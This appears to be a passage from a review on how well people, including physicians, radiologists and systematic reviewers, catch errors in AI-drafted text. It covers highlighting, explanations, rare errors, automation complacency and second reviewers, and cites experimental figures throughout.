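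Knowing the subject does little to help a reviewer notice what the highlighting leaves out. In one problem from Nguyen and colleagues, the highlighting marked only two of a kicker's three field goals. A football coach new to the passage could learn of the third only by reading the rest, though someone who had read the passage the day before might well remember it. Physicians have a slight advantage with hospital letters because they know what such letters usually contain, and may look for a follow-up plan even if nothing is highlighted.

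**Splitting.** In experiments that Kalyuga reviews, Pollock and colleagues (2002) taught the elements of a complex topic one at a time before showing how they interact. Compared with teaching everything together, this helped beginners (effect sizes of 0.63 to 1.13) but did little for advanced learners or set them back (0.11 to −0.56). Similarly, an expert who knows the document should gain little from a list of claims they could have picked out themselves.

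An expert new to the document still has to verify each detail, so a list should help them avoid skipping one. But a list can also remove a cue that only an expert would notice. For example, a physician may doubt that breathlessness was a reason to stop lisinopril, but won't see that claim if the list separates the two facts.

Experts and beginners want different amounts of explanation. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), some workers found detailed AI explanations a hindrance, while trainees could find short ones insufficient. One participant designed a version for each group. Explanations might also lower performance. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who worked alongside an AI agent scored 125.0 on average without explanations and 114.2 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

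Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) partly tested this question in *AI Knows Best?*. They had 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort rather than ability. GPT-4 suggested a verdict, which was right in 16 of every 20 cases. Sometimes it also highlighted words in the tutor's message, gave written reasons, or did both. The table shows how often, on average, participants' final judgements matched the AI's, and the sensitivity (d′) calculated from those averages.

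| The verdict came with | Tutors accepted (right / wrong) | Tutors' d′ | Others accepted (right / wrong) | Others' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 79.4% / 66.0% | 0.41 | 86.6% / 75.5% | 0.42 |
| Highlights | 79.8% / 65.4% | 0.44 | 90.1% / 79.2% | 0.47 |
| Written reasons | 84.4% / 75.0% | 0.34 | 88.5% / 79.7% | 0.37 |
| Both | 84.0% / 71.8% | 0.42 | 91.7% / 83.9% | 0.39 |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, was low and nearly the same in every group and condition, but the threshold for accepting a verdict differed. Tutors accepted fewer verdicts than the other group, whether the AI was right or wrong, and written reasons made both groups accept more. Tutors took 10.3 seconds per judgement with written reasons, compared with 5.9 for the verdict alone, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This fits the prediction that an expert new to the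 material reads longer and agrees more often without getting better at telling right from wrong.

But the tutors were hardly experts at this task. Their average age was 22, and without AI help they judged 69.6% of the messages correctly, compared with 71.4% for the people recruited online. Everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise. The tutors' reluctance to accept the AI's verdicts may therefore have come from professional confidence rather than greater knowledge. There was no source document either, so the written reasons could not point to evidence. An explanation that identifies the line in the letter and describes how it differs from the claim gives a physician something to verify, and could raise sensitivity where these reasons did not.

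## How professional reviewers check AI text at work

A physician who checks an AI summary at work is responsible for the result, may have dozens more to read that day, and doesn't know whether the next one contains an error. Few studies have measured how well people check under these conditions. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-drafted reports on medical images and rated none as having a low risk of bias. They could not pool the results for any outcome because no two studies had measured the same thing in compatible ways. Field studies more often record how long the work took and how good the finished document was than how many of the AI's errors the reviewers caught.

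### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tracked an error in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a virtual version of a Seoul hospital's record system. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a new order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds.

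The 50 drafts contained one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. With one error and six people, the true share of physicians who would remove such an error could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same patient shortly before, which made the error easier to catch and saved them time.

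The drafts also had six omissions. Of the 36 notes that the physicians wrote without AI, 21 left out the same items. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items weren't important, but it also suggests that many physicians would not have noticed they were missing. The researchers did not check how often the physicians added the missing items to the drafts.

Editing made the drafts shorter but may have made them slightly less accurate. Three other physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the raw drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited drafts 4.38 and the notes written without AI 4.20. These raters agreed poorly about correctness, and the gap between raw and edited drafts was not significant in an analysis of only the first 50 cases each rated.

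Physicians can also edit a draft by telling the AI what to change. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The ophthalmologists wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts themselves, and told the AI how to revise others. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. One likely reason is that the AI can alter sentences the physician has already checked, so the physician would have to reread the whole answer.

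Clinicians seem to be good at rejecting drafts with obvious faults. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic checker to count errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, 60% below the comparison rate of 0.69. The remaining errors were more often subtle failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling a patient when to seek urgent help. Many of these are omissions, so there is no faulty sentence for the reader to notice.

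*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports a much larger benefit from reviewing notes made with speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers probably can't match that reduction with AI-written notes, because a language model's inventions usually read well, while a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The paper also reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for 20 patients. Clinical fellows took longer to check a Traceable Text summary and propose corrections, at 10 to 25 minutes per summary.

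Much of the editing has little to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved passages to other headings and cut repetition. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how carefully a clinician checked a note. The reliance measure in the PaperTrail study had the same weakness.

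Reviewers can't fill some gaps from the draft alone. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* quotes a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the medications but left out why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician had never treated the patient and would have had to work out the reasoning from the original records.

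Links to those records can save time. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries that link key details about patients with heart failure to the source documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on the summaries often finished chart review tasks faster and were no less accurate. People using basketball summaries linked to table cells also became faster but not more accurate.

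### Researchers who check extracted data

Researchers who write a systematic review collect all the studies on a question and copy the relevant details of each one into a table. This copying, called data extraction, is slow and easy to get wrong. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested AI help with this step in six ongoing reviews. One team extracted 9,341 data elements from 63 studies by hand. In parallel, older versions of Claude did a first extraction from the same studies, and a person verified it.

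The data that Claude extracted and a person verified were 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for the data extracted by hand. Major errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%), and AI help saved a median of 41 minutes per study. We can't tell from the final accuracy what share of Claude's errors the reviewers fixed without knowing how many it made. They would have fixed half of its errors if it got 18% of the elements wrong, but only a tenth if it got 10% wrong.

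Most of the errors left in the verified data were missing values. When the AI-assisted process entered a value, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it found only 89.4% of the values it should have found. A reviewer can check an entered value by looking up one number, but has to search the whole paper to find a missing one.

*Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* shows the same imbalance before human review. The model extracted 117,889 data points with a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.6%, or roughly 2,100 wrong values and 4,100 missing ones. Extraction with human verification took 64.5 minutes per article, of which the AI took 4.5.

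Two more studies give comparable times. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the AI's entries agreed with a human reviewer's about 90% of the time overall but only 77.5% for statistical results. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* covers 38 summaries by 21 therapists at a Japanese hospital, including 16 from before the hospital introduced the AI system. The table gives medians for the two kinds of discharge document and averages for data extraction.

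| Work | By hand | AI draft and human review |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency discharge note (Song and colleagues) | 69.5 s | 32.0 s |
| Rehabilitation discharge summary (*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow*) | 23 min | 10 min |
| Extraction with a customised ChatGPT (*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT*) | 36 min | 13.4 min |
| Extraction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet*) | about 240 min | 64.5 min |

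AI help cut the time by half to three quarters in all four. Part of that saving could come from less checking, since reviewers who skim the draft finish sooner. AI help doesn't always save time, though. Huang and colleagues describe a study of brain scans in which AI help reduced reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but AI drafts of the written conclusions increased editing time.

### The share caught depends on what counts as an error

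To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, researchers need to know how many errors there were. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to count the errors made by three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the scribes and got 565 notes. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. By this method, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. For example, two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations that had taken place by telephone.

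The count depended heavily on how strict the models' instructions were. In a sample of the notes, one model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. A clinician who corrected 50 errors would therefore appear to have caught most of the errors by the strict standard but only a small share by the lenient one.

Human review didn't settle which standard was right. A physician on the research team reviewed 30 possible errors without knowing the models' verdicts. The physician judged 20 of the 21 confirmed errors to be real, but also all nine that the models had rejected. Fox and colleagues explain that the models often rejected real faults for being minor or for following a note-writing convention. People may also tend to agree that a suspected error is real when they see it beside the relevant text. In a second sample, an independent clinician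 upheld all 12 confirmed errors.

Fox and colleagues also discuss a vendor's evaluation of its own scribe across 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automatic reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor deliberately chose two methods that differed in sensitivity, and some of what the automatic reviewer flagged may not have mattered to a clinician, so the gap doesn't show that the clinicians missed three quarters of the faulty notes.

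Physicians can also judge the notes from their own visits, because they were present. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for errors. Fox and colleagues reported that accidental omission was the most common problem, found in 18% of the assessed notes. This figure includes only the omissions that the physicians noticed, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

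Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenters know where the errors are. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes one in which Gertz and colleagues added omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right to a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists and trainees 80.0%. The fastest reader took 25.1 seconds per report. These rates are probably higher than they would be for claims that an AI made up in everyday work, because the readers knew they were looking for errors and could spot a spelling mistake without checking any evidence.

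### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this for visual search in 2005, and researchers have since found the same pattern in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of the images showed cancerous cells. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

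Such a shift can be sensible. When errors are rare, a claim that looks slightly doubtful is probably fine, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept claims more readily. Signal detection theory gives the size of the ideal shift in the threshold c from its value when half the outputs are wrong:

change in c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d′

Here p is again the share of outputs that are correct, and ln is the natural logarithm. The careful reviewer from the earlier example has a d′ of 1.88 and accepts 20% of wrong outputs when half of all outputs are wrong. The table shows what share of wrong outputs this reviewer would accept as errors become rarer, if their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones stays the same.

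| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs accepted, full shift | Wrong outputs accepted, half of that shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% |
| 1% | 95% | 65% |

The calculation assumes that accepting an error, compared with rejecting a sound output, is no worse at work than in the experiment. If it is nine times worse at work, the ideal threshold when 10% of outputs are wrong is the same as in the experiment. A physician who gives full weight to the harm to patients may therefore catch far more errors than the table suggests.

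In many of the experiments on layout, about half of the outputs were wrong. If reviewers at work become less vigilant when errors are rare, as the students did, those experiments overstate the share of errors that people catch in practice. Projections from them to a system that is right 99% of the time, such as the one for Nguyen and colleagues' coloured answers, then probably underestimate how many errors people would accept. The ranking of two layouts may be more reliable than either catch rate, if rare errors shift reviewers' threshold for flagging an answer by similar amounts in both.

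Errors can seem common or rare to a reviewer, depending on whether they are counted per note or per sentence. Nearly a third of the notes that Fox and colleagues examined had an error, which is close to the error rate in an experiment. But clinicians read notes sentence by sentence, and Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors labelled 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, or about one in 68. A clinician who expects every note to need a correction may read differently from one who expects every sentence to be right.

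No published experiment seems to have varied the share of wrong AI texts while keeping the errors the same. The discharge notes from Seoul are the closest example of rare errors at work. One of the 50 drafts included an invented splint, and five of the six physicians caught it. But they already knew the case, and an invented splint is much easier to notice than a changed digit. A direct test would give two groups of physicians the same faulty summary mixed in with 50 others, with most of the others correct for one group and half of them wrong for the other.

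### Reliable systems, heavy workloads and tired reviewers

Reviewers can also become less careful because they have come to trust the system. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation research found that people monitor reliable systems less closely, especially when they have other tasks. The cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues predicts the same for AI text.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that built up trust in this way. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures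 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience therefore only partly protected the radiologists. The advice was wrong, not merely redundant, so this is not expertise reversal. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them, so failing to open it was not the problem. But all of them saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that run of good advice. Because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, they also had far more chances to become suspicious than most users of a good system.

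Other health professionals also follow wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 of them were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* adds that people can fail to act because the AI did not prompt them to. If a summary leaves out the request to repeat Mrs Hale's blood tests, a doctor who relies on the summary may never order them.

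A heavy workload leaves less time to act on doubts. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day, and attributes error rates of up to 15% to 20% in radiology reports to stress, fatigue and differences in expertise. These error rates are for reports written by people, and they don't separate fatigue from the other causes. Lack of time may be why the NASA researchers in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail but kept as much of the AI's text as they did without it. Few, if any, studies of AI text have compared the errors that the same reviewer catches at the start and end of a shift.

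### Changes to the review procedure

If people miss errors because they rarely see them, planting more errors could help. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Some images had known answers, and participants got feedback on those. The share of cancerous cells was always 20% in the images without known answers. In the images with feedback, it was 20% for some participants and 50% for others.

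Participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one, but they also raised more false alarms. The balanced feedback therefore seems mainly to have made participants more willing to report a cancerous cell. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. The researchers then used the images with known answers to correct the probabilities statistically, which substantially reduced the remaining errors. These results come from single images that can be judged at a glance, and they may not apply to a page of text.

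Planted errors add to the reviewer's work. Suppose one AI summary in 50 is wrong. A hospital would have to add four or five faulty summaries to every 50 real ones to make one in ten of the summaries a physician sees wrong, which means about 9% more reading. It would have to add 48 to make half of them wrong, which would nearly double the reading. The hospital would also need a reliable way to keep the planted summaries out of patients' records.

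**A second reviewer** helps only as far as the two people miss different errors. If each misses a share m of the errors, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. Two reviewers who each miss 30% will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, 19.5% if r is 0.5, and 30% if they always miss the same ones. Reviewers who read the same misleading highlight or the same fluent explanation may well have a high r. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this argument about physicians and AI systems, and proposes that hospitals audit whether the two fail on the same cases before relying on one to catch the other's mistakes.

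How reviewers' verdicts are combined also affects how many errors they catch. Epping and colleagues found that when only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, a majority vote among seven students missed more of those cells than a single student did. Each student missed slightly more than half of them, so the majority was usually wrong about them. For rare errors, a better rule is to look again whenever any reviewer objects. Two independent reviewers who each miss 51% of errors would then together miss only about 26%, though they would also raise more false alarms.

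An AI checker is a cheap second reviewer. In the experiment by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the seeded errors. It took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03 per report, compared with $0.42 for the fastest human reader. If GPT-4 and the less senior radiologists missed errors independently, together they would miss about 3.5% of them. If GPT-4 missed only errors that the radiologists also missed, together they would still miss 17.3%. A checker built on the same model that wrote the text seems more likely to miss that model's errors. Even double reading by experienced radiologists misses up to 10% of subtle but important errors, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*.

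**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** may do little to stop a reviewer from being led by it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people stop and reconsider, failed to reduce diagnostic errors by medical students. That trial did not involve AI, but the physicians who answered medical questions alone before seeing AI advice still gave in to most of the wrong advice when they thought a cited source supported it.

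Judging a case before seeing the AI's output also takes a lot of work, because the reviewer has to do the task that the AI was meant to save. The emergency physicians in Seoul in effect did this, since they had written their own note on each case before they saw the draft. The two steps together took over 100 seconds per note, compared with about 70 for writing it alone. In data extraction, a person could fill in the table independently and then compare it with the AI's version. The two processes that Gartlehner and colleagues compared agreed on 77.2% of data elements, so someone would have to settle more than 2,000 disagreements across 63 studies. The reviewer would at least know which value to check in which paper, including values that one version had left out.
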